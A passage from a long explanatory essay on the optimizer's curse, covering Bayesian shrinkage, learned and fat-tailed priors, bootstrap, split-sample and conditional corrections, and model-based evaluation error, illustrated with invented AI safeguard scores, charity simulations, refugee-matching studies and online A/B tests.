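$$\text{expected disappointment}=(a'-a)\,c_n\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}$$

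Taking estimates at face value means setting a′ = 1. With ten options, a standard error of 1 and a true spread of 1, the resulting disappointment is 1.09. If the team shrinks its estimates but assumes a true spread of 2, it keeps 80% of the winner's lead instead of the correct 50%, and the disappointment is still 0.65. If it assumes a spread of 0.5, it keeps only 20%, and the winner turns out 0.65 better than predicted.

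The result also depends on describing the errors accurately. Bias is the most obvious problem. If every test overstates the benefit by 1, each posterior mean is too high by a, the weight on the estimate. This weight is close to 1 for the best-tested safeguards, so the prior removes little of the bias in their estimates. A team that knows the typical size of the bias but not its direction can add the square of that size to s². For a test with a standard error of 1 and a typical bias of 2, s² becomes 1 + 4 = 5. With a true spread of 2, the weight on the estimate then falls from 0.8 to 0.44.

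Selective reporting is another problem. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, a paper from Meta, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) explain that posterior means need no further adjustment for selection if a company tests many different product changes and launches those that do well. The means do need adjustment if the company tests one change several times and uses only the runs that passed. Suppose a developer runs five tests of one safeguard, each with a standard error of 1, and reports only the best score. That score will be 1.16 too high on average. An analyst who treats it as the result of a single test and gives it a weight of 0.8 will still overestimate the safeguard by 0.93 on average.

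### An invented example with six safeguards

In this invented example, a team has tested six safeguards, A to F. Each safeguard's score is the harm it prevents, in millions of dollars, per $1 million spent. From experience with similar measures, the team expects a typical safeguard to score 4 and the true scores to have a spread of 2. The team could test some safeguards more thoroughly than others.

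| Safeguard | Estimate | Standard error | Weight a | Posterior mean, spread 2 | Posterior mean, spread 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 0.8 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| D | 9 | 4 | 0.2 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| E | 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| F | 7 | 2 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 6.7 |

D has the highest estimate by a wide margin, but its standard error is twice the true spread, so the team should count only a fifth of its lead over the prior mean. D's posterior mean is therefore 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 5.0, which puts it third behind B and F. A team that chose D and planned for a score of 9 would, on average, get 4 points less than planned and 0.6 less than if it had chosen B.

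The posterior standard deviations are 0.9 for B, 1.4 for F and 1.8 for D. B's lead over F is tiny by comparison, so the team can't be confident that B is better. The calculation supports choosing B if the team must choose now and cares only about the expected benefit.

With a true spread of 6, D comes first again at about 7.5, ahead of F at 6.7 and B at 5.9. A score of 9 is then unremarkable for a safeguard of this kind, so it is less likely to be due to noise. If the prior mean stays at 4, B leads for spreads up to about 2.2, F leads from there to about 3.7, and D leads above that. The choice therefore depends on the true spread, which none of the six tests measured.

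### Learning the prior from the options

A team unsure of its prior can use a hierarchical model, treating the prior's mean and spread as unknown and estimating them from the safeguards' scores. Each score then provides information about that safeguard and about safeguards of its kind.

The mean is the easier part. Suppose the team's first guess at it is m₀, with a standard deviation of ω. For a given true spread, the updated mean is a weighted average of the guess and the estimates:

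$$\hat m=\frac{m_0/\omega^2+\sum_i V_i/(\tau^2+s_i^2)}{1/\omega^2+\sum_i 1/(\tau^2+s_i^2)}$$

The team then shrinks each estimate toward m̂ instead of m₀. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* recommends Smith and Winkler's version of this method for teams whose own prior is likely to be too wide.

In the example, with a true spread of 2, the estimates for A, B and E each get a weight of 1/5 in this average, C and F get 1/8, and D gets 1/20. If the team's guess of 4 could easily be off by 1, the updated mean is about 4.5, which puts F (5.8) just ahead of B (5.7). If the team has no guess and relies only on the six estimates, the mean is about 5.1, and the top three become F, D and B, with less than 0.3 between first and third. Raising the mean helps the poorly tested safeguards most because their corrected estimates depend most on it.

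The spread of the prior is harder to estimate. The estimates vary because of both real differences and noise, so a simple method is to subtract the average error variance from the variance of the estimates. The six estimates have a variance of 4.67, and their error variances (1, 1, 4, 16, 1 and 4) average 4.5. That leaves an estimated variance of 0.17 for the true values, or a standard deviation of about 0.4. A team that used this figure with a prior mean of 4 would put all six safeguards between 3.9 and 4.3 and conclude that it had learned almost nothing from testing.

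This would be a mistake, because 0.17 is a small difference between two uncertain numbers. Even with the prior mean fixed at 4, a 95% interval for the true spread runs from 0 to about 4.8. That range includes spreads at which B, F and D are each the best choice. A full hierarchical analysis would give the spread its own prior and average the posterior means over all plausible spreads. This is better than picking one value, but with six options the result still depends heavily on the prior for the spread.

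The simple method estimates the true variance much more precisely when there are more options. If the noise is as large as the true spread, the standard error is about 126% of the true variance with six options and about 28% with 106. Simpson used 106 trials, which were all the randomized trials that the Education Endowment Foundation, a British charity, had published by March 2021. He divided each trial's estimated effect by its standard error, fitted a mixture of normal distributions to these ratios, and removed the known noise to recover the distribution of the true ratios. After the adjustment, some programmes ranked below others that had lower raw estimates.

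Simpson's method requires that the collection include tests in which safeguards did poorly. If developers publish only the tests in which their safeguards did well, a prior learned from published tests will have a mean that is too high, and shrinking toward it will leave the estimates too high. The foundation publishes a report on every trial it funds, along with the analysis plan.

Mudd and colleagues estimate the prior's spread from a curated collection of past experiments instead of the current ones, choosing the spread that makes the past results most probable. They set the prior's mean to zero, which they say typically gives less bias than leaving the estimates unadjusted. An AI company that has tested dozens of safeguards could do something similar, but a company assessing its first few has to get the prior from elsewhere, and people disagree about whether it can.

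A learned prior also can't remove a bias that all the estimates share. If every test overstates the benefit by 1, the learned mean is 1 too high, and so is every posterior mean. A prior mean from an outside source would correct part of the bias.

### When shrinkage changes the choice

If all the standard errors are equal, every option has the same a, so shrinking the estimates toward a common prior mean lowers the winner's score but doesn't change the ranking. The ranking can change only when the standard errors differ, because the estimates for less-tested options then shrink more. B's estimate is 2 above the prior mean and D's is 5 above, but after shrinkage the better-tested B is 1.6 above and D is only 1 above.

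The correction raises estimates that are below the prior mean, and it raises noisy ones more than reliable ones. If the team had a seventh safeguard with an estimate of 1 and a standard error of 4, its posterior mean would be 3.4. It would then rank above E, whose estimate of 3 is higher and far more reliable.

This explains an apparent disagreement about how harmful the optimizer's curse is. In July 2026, Gelman wrote that the curse doesn't make the decision a bad one. He was commenting on *The best cause will disappoint you*, a post from earlier that year by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, whose simulations seem to show the opposite.

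In the first simulation, titotal invents 30 charities whose true effects average zero lives saved per million dollars, with a standard deviation (τ) of 100. The estimates all have a standard error (s) of 50. Over 10,000 runs, the top estimate was typically too high by about 50 lives, or 25% of the true value. The top-scoring charity was truly the best in a narrow majority of runs, and usually in the top three otherwise. This agrees with Gelman that the estimate is wrong but picking the top charity is still the right policy. The size of the error also matches the formula, which for a prior mean of zero gives an overestimate of (1 − a)/a = s²/τ² = 25% of the true value.

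The second simulation splits the 30 charities into 15 well-evidenced ones, with a standard error of 50 as before, and 15 speculative ones, with a standard error of 200. The true effects in both groups come from the same distribution, so neither kind is better on average. Choosing the highest estimate picked a speculative charity 93% of the time, and the choice between the two groups' top-ranked charities was wrong about 70% of the time. A donor who ignored the speculative charities would have saved nearly twice as many lives.

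The normal model explains the factor of two. For speculative charities, a is 0.2, and the best of fifteen has an average estimate of about 388 lives but a true value of about 78. For well-evidenced charities, a is 0.8, and the best of fifteen has an average estimate of 194 and a true value of 155. The noisier test gives its winner a higher estimate but is worse at finding good charities.

When titotal multiplied each estimate by its factor a, the average overestimate disappeared, and a speculative charity needed an original estimate four times as high as a well-evidenced one's to rank level with it. The corrected rule chose a well-evidenced charity 90% of the time and chose correctly between the two front-runners 75% of the time. On average it saved more lives than either taking the estimates at face value or ignoring speculative charities, because it could still pick a speculative charity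 whose score was high enough.

Gelman's remark holds when the estimates are equally precise, and titotal's second result shows what can happen when they aren't. Gelman also notes that Smith and Winkler studied choices among many options with different levels of uncertainty, while his paper with Rogard and Lu dealt with many separate choices between two options. In a single choice between two options, if the team has no outside information about the mean, the learned mean lies between the two estimates. Shrinkage then moves both toward it without reversing their order, however unequal their precision. With three or more options, or with an outside prior mean, unequal precision can change the order.

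A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* offered a simpler illustration with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. In the reader's draw, five of the nine labels exceeded 50 and the highest was 60. Anyone who trusts the labels picks the box labeled 60, expects 60 coins and gets 45.

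Uncertain options can still be worth choosing, because shrinkage depends on the size of the noise relative to the true spread, as titotal stresses. If one kind of safeguard has twice the standard error of another but also twice the true spread, both have the same a. A new kind of safeguard may be hard to test, but its true value may also vary more than that of, say, another version of an existing classifier. Different kinds may also have different prior means, in which case shrinkage can reorder even equally well-tested options. Suppose two safeguards both have a = 0.5, with estimates of 7 and 6. If the first belongs to a kind that averages 2 and the second to a kind that averages 5, their posterior means are 4.5 and 5.5.

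The errors may also be correlated, for example because one panel of experts supplied the same inputs for every safeguard. titotal warns that a correction that assumes independent errors will then be too strong. Suppose two safeguards have estimates of 7 and 5, both with a standard error of 2, and the prior has a mean of 4 and a spread of 2. If the errors are independent, the team should keep half of each estimate's lead over the prior mean, which gives posterior means of 5.5 and 4.5. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, they mostly cancel in the difference between the two estimates, so the team should keep 80% of that difference. They don't cancel in the average of the two estimates, so the team should keep only 36% of the average's lead over the prior mean. The posterior means are then 5.5 and 3.9. The first safeguard's value hardly changes, but its lead over the second grows from 1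 to 1.6.

### Fat tails

In the normal model, the team shrinks every score's distance from the mean by the same percentage. A safeguard that scores 50 above the mean loses ten times as much as one that scores 5 above it. That is reasonable if true values follow a normal distribution, which makes extreme values almost impossible. But the harm a safeguard prevents may follow a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few options are many times better than the rest. An extreme score is then more likely to reflect a high true value, and the team should shrink it less.

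Mudd and colleagues build this into their method. They give each experiment its own prior variance, which grows with the size of the experiment's estimated effect. If x is an estimate's lead over the prior mean, their rule sets that variance to (x² + τ²)/4. (They write τ for what is here τ².) The amount the rule subtracts is then

$$\frac{4s^2x}{x^2+\tau^2+4s^2}$$

which approaches zero as x grows. With a standard error of 2 and τ = 2, the two rules compare as follows:

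| Lead over the prior mean | Normal prior subtracts | Fat-tailed rule subtracts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.8 |

With the same mean of 4 and τ = 2, the fat-tailed rule puts D back in first place among the six safeguards with 5.6, while F and B both score about 5.3. A weakness of the rule in such a case is that it widens D's prior because D's estimate is high, regardless of how noisy that estimate is. However, an exact calculation with the underlying prior, a Cauchy distribution, also puts D first, with 5.9 against 5.8 for F and 5.6 for B. This is partly because the Cauchy prior is also wider near its centre, with half of all safeguards within 2 points of the mean, compared with 68% under the normal prior. The choice among these three safeguards therefore depends on the prior's shape as well as its spread.

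Fat tails in the errors call for the opposite treatment. Suppose nine tests in ten have a standard error of 1, but one in ten goes badly wrong (perhaps a grading script fails) and has a standard error of 10. The team can't tell which tests went wrong. With a prior mean of 4 and a true spread of 2, the correct posterior means are:

| Estimate | Probability that the test went wrong | Posterior mean |
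|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 5.5 |
| 9 | 21% | 7.2 |
| 12 | 92% | 4.8 |
| 14 | nearly 100% | 4.4 |

A safeguard that scores 12 should rank below one that scores 9 or even 6, because beyond a certain point a higher score is mainly evidence that something is wrong with the test. In this case shrinkage can change the order even though the team tested every safeguard in the same way. The rule that equal standard errors preserve the order therefore depends on the errors being normal.

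Cost-effectiveness estimates for safeguards probably have fat tails of both kinds, because they are products of several uncertain inputs. If the true values and the errors are both roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the team can apply the shrinkage formula to the logarithms. Suppose that estimates are typically off by a factor of 3 and that true values typically differ from the middle one by the same factor. Then a is one half on the logarithmic scale, and if a safeguard seems 5.4 times as good as the middle one, the posterior median is √5.4 ≈ 2.3 times as good. The posterior mean, which the proof of zero disappointment requires, is higher, at about 3.1, because there is a small chance that the safeguard is far better.

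A team can't tell from an extreme score alone, such as a 14, whether the safeguard is excellent or the test is broken, and the right responses to the two are nearly opposite. To decide how heavy the tails of the error distribution should be, the team needs a record of how far off earlier tests of similar safeguards proved to be when somebody repeated them.

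## Objections to the prior, and methods that do without one

Few teams have such a record. Without one, they must guess how much safeguards really differ and how inaccurate their tests are, and a correction based on guesses may not be worth making. Christian Smith (not the Smith of Smith and Winkler) argued in 2019 that it often isn't. He had been the main analyst working on cost-effectiveness models at GiveWell, a charity evaluator.

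### Is a guessed prior better than none?

Christian Smith calls the Bayesian correction a wrong-way reduction, which Meaningness' *Wrong-way reductions* defines as the mistake of replacing a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder or even impossible to solve. To use the correction to find which of ten charities does the most good, for example, a donor must first know how the true effects of such charities are distributed, and usually nobody has the data for that. Smith also denies that ignorance can always be expressed as a probability distribution.

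The six safeguards in the last section show how serious this objection is. Their scores were compatible with any true spread from 0 to about 4.8, and the best choice changed twice within that range. The correction replaced the team's uncertainty about the scores with uncertainty about the spread, which is easier to overlook.

Defenders of the correction reply that nobody can avoid using a prior, because taking estimates at face value gives the same answers as assuming an infinitely wide one. Nobody thinks safeguards differ that much, so a rough guess only has to be more accurate than that assumption. Suppose a team should keep a fraction a of the winner's lead over the average but keeps a′ instead. Its average error in predicting the winner's true value is then proportional to |a′ − a|, compared with 1 − a if it makes no correction. If the noise is at least as large as the true spread, a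 is at most one half, and no guess at the spread can make the prediction worse. If the spread is twice the noise, a is 0.8, and the guess helps only if a′ is above 0.6.

A rough prior is therefore safe to use when tests are noisy but can do harm when tests are precise. This calculation assumes that the tests are equally precise and that the prior mean is correct. When some safeguards are much better tested than others, the rough prior also affects which one the team picks, and Christian Smith's objection is much harder to answer.

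His alternatives have their own problems. He recommends looking at a question through several models and distrusting any single one. But if a team tries ten models and picks the safeguard that looks good in most of them, luck also affects how many models favor each safeguard. A team can also survey experts, but their ratings are noisy estimates too, and the team would still be choosing the highest.

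### GiveWell's discounts

GiveWell took the criticism seriously but didn't adopt a formula. It replied that it had spent time the previous year looking for a way to adjust its models and found nothing promising. Instead, it gives weight to qualitative factors, avoids relying on small differences in estimated cost-effectiveness, and pays for research that could prove its conclusions wrong.

GiveWell does discount particular estimates that it distrusts. Much of the case for deworming children rests on a study that found large gains in their later income, in an area where infections were far heavier than in many places where charities now work. GiveWell multiplies the estimated gain by 0.13. In the normal model with a prior mean of zero, 0.13 is the right weight if the standard error is about 2.6 times the spread of true effects, so the multiplier works like a strong prior applied to one estimate.

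This risks discounting an estimate twice. If an analyst has already cut an effect from 100 to 13 because large effects are implausible, a general correction for the optimizer's curse would cut it again for the same reason, and repeating the 0.13 multiplier would leave 1.7. A team that applies a formula should therefore apply it to the raw test results, not to figures an analyst has already discounted.

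A different weakness of discounting case by case is that analysts tend to look hardest at the options near the top of the list. Once they have marked those down, an option they examined less closely may rank first with its chance overestimate uncorrected. Analysts can prevent this only by examining every option to the same standard.

### A correction that depends on the guesses

The guesses matter more when there is less evidence. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) is about human extinction, for which there are no past cases to learn from. titotal simulates an evaluator who estimates the probabilities of 100 threats and ranks them. The true probabilities start at one in ten million and follow a power law, so that threats ten times as likely are a tenth as common. Each estimate is the true probability multiplied by a random factor that lies between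 1/100 and 100 about 68% of the time.

Over several thousand runs, the evaluator overestimated the probability of the top-ranked threat by a median factor of about 60,000. The estimate was typically around 1% when the true probability was around one in a million. In one run, the estimate was 6.64% and the true probability was 0.00002%.

Both main assumptions are guesses, as titotal acknowledges. The power law is borrowed from phenomena such as earthquakes, wars and terrorist attacks, where it describes large and small events of one kind, not differences between kinds of threat. The size of the errors comes from how much experts disagree in surveys, and experts can disagree by more or less than they are wrong. Solving the same model with other guesses gives very different answers:

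| Typical error in one estimate | Threats ranked | Median overestimate of the top threat |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 100 | about 3 times |
| Factor of 10 | 100 | about 100 times |
| Factor of 100 | 10 | about 800 times |
| Factor of 100 | 100 | about 60,000 times |

Only the last row is titotal's own result. The model also treats each estimate as a raw measurement. If experts already lower their answers because extinction is rare, their estimates are closer to posterior means, and dividing them by 60,000 would be another case of double discounting.

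The simulation is good evidence that the curse can be enormous when errors span orders of magnitude, but it doesn't give the factor by which to divide a particular estimate. Similarly, a team that estimates a safeguard's benefit by multiplying several expert guesses can't calculate the correction if it doesn't know whether its estimates are off by a factor of 3 or 100.

### Does a posterior mean need a further correction?

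Statisticians who accept priors have still disagreed about whether to adjust for selection. Philip Dawid set out the puzzle in *Selection Paradoxes of Bayesian Inference* (1994). A Bayesian analyst who has used all the data learns nothing from being told that an option came first, because the data already imply it, so no adjustment for selection is necessary. But if the prior is very wide, the posterior mean is almost the same as the raw estimate. A Bayesian and a classical statistician would then report nearly the same number for the winner, but only the classical statistician would say it needs correcting.

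Dawid argued that the mathematically convenient priors statisticians use for many quantities at once have unreasonable implications. In *Adjusted Bayesian Inference for Selected Parameters* (2012), Daniel Yekutieli concluded that Bayesians do have to adjust for selection if the prior is non-informative, or if the true value is a fixed constant instead of a draw from a population.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the prior is right. As *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* notes, posterior means are free of disappointment only if the team's prior matches the distribution of the true values. A further correction would then be a mistake, but if the team chose a wide prior only to avoid taking a position, the winner's estimate stays too high. A regulator who doesn't share the developer's prior has good reason to want a method that doesn't depend on it.

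### Fresh tests and split samples

A team can avoid the prior by measuring its chosen safeguard on data that played no part in the choice, most simply by running a fresh test. In the earlier example of ten classifiers that each block 90% of attacks, the winner scored about 94% on average. On a fresh set of attacks it will average 90%, because the luck that put it first doesn't carry over. The fresh score is unbiased however the true values are distributed.

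A fresh test of the winner protects against the optimizer's curse for only one decision. If the team rejects the winner because of a poor fresh score, tests the runner-up, and continues until it gets a result it likes, it is selecting on luck again. A fresh test also doesn't correct any bias it shares with the first test, such as a reliance on old attacks.

A team that can't run a second test can split the attacks from the first, choosing the winner on one half and scoring it on the other. The winner's score is then unbiased, but the choice and the score each rest on half the data, which makes standard errors √2 times as large. If the true scores of two safeguards differ by one standard error of a score based on all the data, choosing on half the data raises the chance of picking the worse one from 24% to 31%.

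Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost precision. The team also chooses a safeguard on the second half of the data and scores it on the first, then averages the two scores. If the two choices differ, the average describes neither safeguard. If the team deploys the safeguard that scores best on the full data, the cross-fitted score will be slightly too low on average, because the team picks the better safeguard more often with the full data than with either half. In the example, the shortfall is about 0.07 standard errors.

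### Bootstrap corrections and conditional intervals

Other methods use all the data to choose and then correct the winner's score. The bootstrap estimates the overestimate by imitating the test. The team draws a new sample of the same size from its own results, with replacement, and notes which safeguard wins in that sample. It then compares the winner's score in the new sample with the same safeguard's score in the original data. After B repetitions, the estimated overestimate is

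$$\hat b=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{r=1}^{B}\Big(V^{(r)}_{k_r}-V_{k_r}\Big)$$

where k_r is the winner in sample r, V^{(r)} is its score there, and V is its score in the original data. The team subtracts this amount from the score it reports.

The bootstrap treats the original scores as the true values. But noise spreads those scores out, so the safeguards differ more in the simulations than in reality. For two equally good safeguards with normal errors, the bootstrap removes only about 71% of the overestimate on average. Statisticians have proposed variants that draw smaller samples or first test whether the options are tied. *Valuing Winners* finds that their results depend heavily on their settings, and that some overcorrect, leaving the winner's estimate too low.

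*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) estimates the winner's true value from how its score would be distributed, given that it won. If the errors are independent and normal, this is a normal distribution cut off below the runner-up's score. The corrected estimate is the true value for which the observed score would be the median of this truncated distribution. Using other percentiles instead of the median gives an interval.

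The correction depends on how close the runner-up was. For a winning classifier that blocked 94% of attacks, with a standard error of 3 points, the corrected estimate is about 93.6% if the runner-up blocked 90% and about 88.5% if it blocked 93%. If the runner-up blocked 93.9%, the estimate falls to about 32%, which is implausible. In near-ties, the conditional intervals can also become infinitely long.

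Andrews and his co-authors therefore combine the method with a simpler interval wide enough to cover all the options at once. With two options and the settings *Valuing Winners* uses, the combination keeps the corrected estimate within about three standard errors of the score, so in the last case the estimate couldn't fall below about 85%.

### Which method does best

Berman, Zhang and Zhao compared these methods in *Valuing Winners*. They simulated experiments with two treatments and 20 to 100 participants, and ran 20,000 repetitions of each set-up. They measured the difference between treatments by Cohen's d, the gap in true means divided by the standard deviation of individual outcomes. With 50 people per treatment, a d of 0.2 is a gap of 1.4 standard errors, and a d of 0.8 is a gap of 5.7. The table gives the methods they recommend for reducing average bias and regret:

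| Difference (d) | Bias against the chosen treatment | Bias against the best treatment | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | No difference |
| 0.2 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | Uncorrected |
| 0.5 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | Uncorrected |
| 0.8 | Uncorrected | Uncorrected | Uncorrected |

When treatments differ greatly, the estimate needs little correction. At a gap of 5.7 standard errors, the better treatment is almost always chosen, so luck barely affects the choice and a correction mostly adds noise. When the differences are small, the overestimate is worth removing, and cross-fitting does this best on average.

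The uncorrected ranking does best on regret because regret depends only on which treatment the experimenter picks. Splitting the sample leaves only half the data for that choice. The bootstrap changes the winner's reported value without changing which treatment wins, so it has the same regret as making no correction. An experimenter can therefore pick the winner with all the data and correct its estimate afterwards.

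However, Berman and his co-authors gave every treatment the same number of participants, so all the estimates were about equally precise. Shrinking such estimates toward a common mean doesn't change their order either. Their result therefore doesn't contradict titotal's simulation of 30 charities, where half the estimates were four times as noisy as the rest and choosing by the uncorrected ranking led to bad picks. A team comparing a well-tested classifier with a barely tested one faces a problem more like the one in titotal's simulation.

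A method with low average bias can still produce inaccurate estimates. Berman and his co-authors ran a second simulation, with up to ten treatments, based on data from Optimizely, a platform for testing changes to websites. About 82% of the changes there had no effect. When there were few treatments, cross-fitting again had the least bias, but shrinkage with a prior learned from the data had the lowest mean squared error. The bootstrap overtook shrinkage on mean squared error as the number of treatments grew. An experimenter who wants one estimate to be close to the truth may accept a little bias in exchange for much less noise.

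Noise matters most when an experimenter is deciding whether to replace something that already works. A correction can widen the uncertainty so much that the experimenter can no longer tell whether the new treatment is better. Berman and his co-authors propose building confidence intervals with empirical likelihood, which doesn't assume normal errors. In their simulations, these intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

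### Choosing the option that tolerates the most error

Ben-Haim accepts that posterior means remove the curse but asks where the analyst is supposed to get the probability distributions. His alternative starts from a required value q, the least that the decision-maker can accept. For each option he calculates how large the error could be before the true value falls below q. If an option has an estimate V and an error scale s, its robustness is

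$$\hat h=\frac{V-q}{s}$$

or zero if this is negative. The rule is to choose the option with the highest robustness.

In the six-safeguard example, B, F and D had estimates of 6, 7 and 9 and standard errors of 1, 2 and 4. If the team needs a score of at least 3, their robustness is 3, 2 and 1.5, so it should choose B. At a required score of 5, all three have a robustness of 1. At 6, their robustness is 0, 0.5 and 0.75, so the team should choose D. Raising the required score therefore shifts the choice from well-tested safeguards towards more uncertain ones with higher estimates.

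This suits a regulator who has set a limit, because the limit supplies the required value, q. A team that wants the most protection for its money has no obvious q to use, and its choice can determine the result.

The rule needs less information than a full prior, but it still relies on assumptions. Ben-Haim shows that the most robust option is also the most likely to meet the requirement if each true value is distributed around its estimate, with the same shape for every option and a spread proportional to s. The analyst doesn't need to know the shape. But centring the true value on the estimate leaves the estimate uncorrected, and the optimizer's curse is a reason to expect a high score from a noisy test to be too high. With the earlier prior (a mean of 4 and a spread of 2), the chances of exceeding 5 are 75% for B, 64% for F and 50% for D, although the robustness rule ranks them equally.

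The rule also does not correct the winner's score. An option with high robustness is more likely than others to have been overestimated, so its true margin over the requirement tends to be smaller than it looks. The team still needs a fresh test or another correction before it reports the residual risk.

### When the error is in the model

All the prior-free corrections of the winner's score assume that the estimates would be right on average if nobody had selected among them. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) study a case where this assumption fails. Analysts fit a model to past data, use it to find the best decision, and then use a model of the same type to estimate the improvement. In a sample of 55 *Management Science* papers that reported such improvements, 53 evaluated them with a model in this way, and 35 of those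 used the same model for both steps.

Their test case is refugee placement. Researchers had proposed using past records to predict how likely each refugee is to find work in each city, then assigning people to the cities that suit them best. Published studies estimated that this would raise employment by 22% to 75%. Bastani and colleagues simulated 43 locations in which a person's chance of a job depended on the person and on the location, but not on the match between them, so no reassignment could raise the expected employment rate as long as every location was full.

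Bastani and colleagues trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, used them to assign 1,000 more, and repeated this 250 times. Boosted decision trees, the kind of model behind one of the published studies, produced estimated gains of around 60% when the true gain was zero. Two other types of model produced smaller false gains. They warn against concluding that those types are safer, because the ranking of the models changed under other settings.

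They also evaluated the assignments with models trained on resampled data. This removed most of the false gain for one type of model. It also reduced the false gain for the boosted trees, though the remaining gain was still large. It didn't help at all for the third type, a regression with a penalty on complexity.

Full sample splitting would remove the error if noise were its only source. Bastani and colleagues use an example to show why it can fail otherwise. In their example, a treatment can take any strength from 0 to 1, and its benefit rises steadily to a maximum at 0.99, then drops to zero at 1. An analyst with unlimited data from randomly chosen strengths fits a straight line through the origin. The line fits very well, with a typical error of about 6% of the maximum benefit. Using it, the analyst would choose a strength of 1 and expect 99.5% of the maximum benefit, but the true benefit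 there is zero.

A second analyst with separate data would fit the same line and confirm the prediction. The line is badly wrong only in a small region, but the optimizer chooses that region. Bastani and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the model is of the right type. Modelling methods usually pull uncertain estimates toward simple patterns, and where data are scarce they do so in the same way on every sample.

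An evaluation based on actual outcomes avoids the problem. In the refugee case, the analyst can restrict the evaluation to people who happened to be sent to the city the algorithm would have chosen, and give more weight to those who were unlikely to be sent there. The resulting estimate is unbiased if past placements were effectively random, but it is noisy because few people qualify when there are 43 locations. Bastani and colleagues think the danger is greatest with a medium amount of data, when a model looks reliable but there are too few outcomes to check it.

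Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), several of whom worked on one of the original refugee studies, have since made this check on real data in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*. The original model predicts a gain of 13.2 percentage points over an employment rate of 33.7%. Three estimates that use actual outcomes put the gain at 9.6, 10.8 and 14.2 points. Bansak and colleagues find no sign that the curse produced the original result. They suggest that their models may have understated the differences between cities, which would offset the optimism.

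The two papers are compatible. Bastani and colleagues say their simulation shows that the usual evaluation would report a gain whether or not the assignments worked, which doesn't prove that the real assignments are ineffective. The check on real data is reassuring but imprecise, because two of its three 95% intervals include zero and all three include a true gain of 5 points, which is well under half the prediction.

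### Safeguards scored through a model of misuse

Neither paper studied AI safeguards, so applying their findings to safeguards is an inference. The uplift model that converts red-team hours into an estimate of prevented harm also predicts outcomes that nobody has observed. Its time-cost curve and assumptions about misusers come largely from expert judgement. If a team uses the model to choose a safeguard and then enters fresh red-team results into the same model, the new estimate no longer depends on luck in the first red-team test, but it still contains every error in the model.

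For example, the model assumes that each misuser spends time getting past the safeguard. In the earlier example, a safeguard that delayed every misuser by five weeks prevented $20 million of harm a year for $5 million, a score of 4. Suppose half of all misusers copy a working attack from the internet and lose no time. The safeguard then prevents only $10 million of harm, and its true score is 2. A fresh red team that has to find its own attacks will measure five weeks again, and the model will again give a score of 4. A different safeguard with a correct score of 3, such as vetting users, would have been the better choice.

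An error of this kind does the most damage when it favours some safeguards over others. Ignoring copied attacks makes safeguards that only cause delay rank too high on cost-effectiveness, whereas a wrong guess at the number of attempts doesn't change the order. A team that ranks by the model's output will therefore tend to pick a safeguard that only causes delay.

The 60% figure doesn't apply to choosing AI safeguards. The refugee algorithm could choose among an enormous number of possible assignments, so it had many chances to pick ones the model overrated. A team comparing five existing safeguards has far fewer. The risk of overestimation should grow if developers generate hundreds of variants and keep the one with the best modelled score, or if they tune a safeguard until the model rates it highly.

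Real outcomes would be the best check, but successful large-scale misuse is rare, and a developer can't observe what would have happened without the safeguard. The developer can still check some of the steps between the safeguard and those outcomes, such as how soon working attacks appear in public and how many banned users return. It can also score the leading safeguards with a second model that makes different assumptions about misusers, though agreement between the two models would be weak evidence if both ignored copied attacks.

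## Forecasts and outcomes in business, transport and public policy

An online shop can see how its sales changed after it launched a new checkout page, and a government learns what a railway cost once the trains are running. Such records show that chosen options often do worse than estimated, but the reason is seldom clear because the optimizer's curse is only one of several possible causes.

### Telling selection from other causes

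Forecasters may be too optimistic about every option they assess, and promoters may misstate figures to win approval. Journals may publish mainly the trials that worked, which inflates readers' expectations. An option may also work less well in a new setting than in the original test.

Publication bias has the same mathematics as the optimizer's curse, since researchers and editors are selecting on noisy estimates. The other three causes would produce a shortfall even if a company picked its options by lottery. Data on the chosen options alone can rarely separate them, but other evidence can:

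| Cause of the shortfall | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Selection on noisy estimates | Rejected options prove better than their estimates |
| Optimism about every option | Rejected options prove worse than their estimates too |
| Deliberate misstatement | The shortfall is larger where the estimator gains from approval |
| Publication bias | The shortfall disappears in a register of all trials |
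| Change of setting | The option still performs as estimated in its original setting |

### Product changes at online companies

Online companies have the best data. In an A/B test, a company shows a new feature to a random group of users and compares them with everyone else. It usually launches features with statistically significant gains and may add up those gains to show what a team achieved in a year.

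According to *MUSE* (2025), a paper on experiments with several treatments, Lee and Shen (2018) examined in *Winner's Curse* how adding up only the significant results inflates the total, and they proposed a correction. Shen also described the problem in a blog post about Airbnb.

The size of the error depends on how strong the true effects are. Suppose a feature has a true effect μ and a standard error s, and the company launches it if its estimate V exceeds a threshold k. Kessler, in *Overcoming the Winner’s Curse*, a paper from Amazon, gives the average overestimate among launched features as

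$$E[V-\mu\mid V>k]=s\,\frac{\phi(z)}{1-\Phi(z)},\qquad z=\frac{k-\mu}{s}$$

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative probability. With the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, the formula gives:

| True effect (standard errors) | Chance of launch | Average overestimate if launched (standard errors) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 2.3 |
| 1 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 52% | 0.8 |
| 3 | 85% | 0.3 |
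| 4 | 98% | 0.05 |

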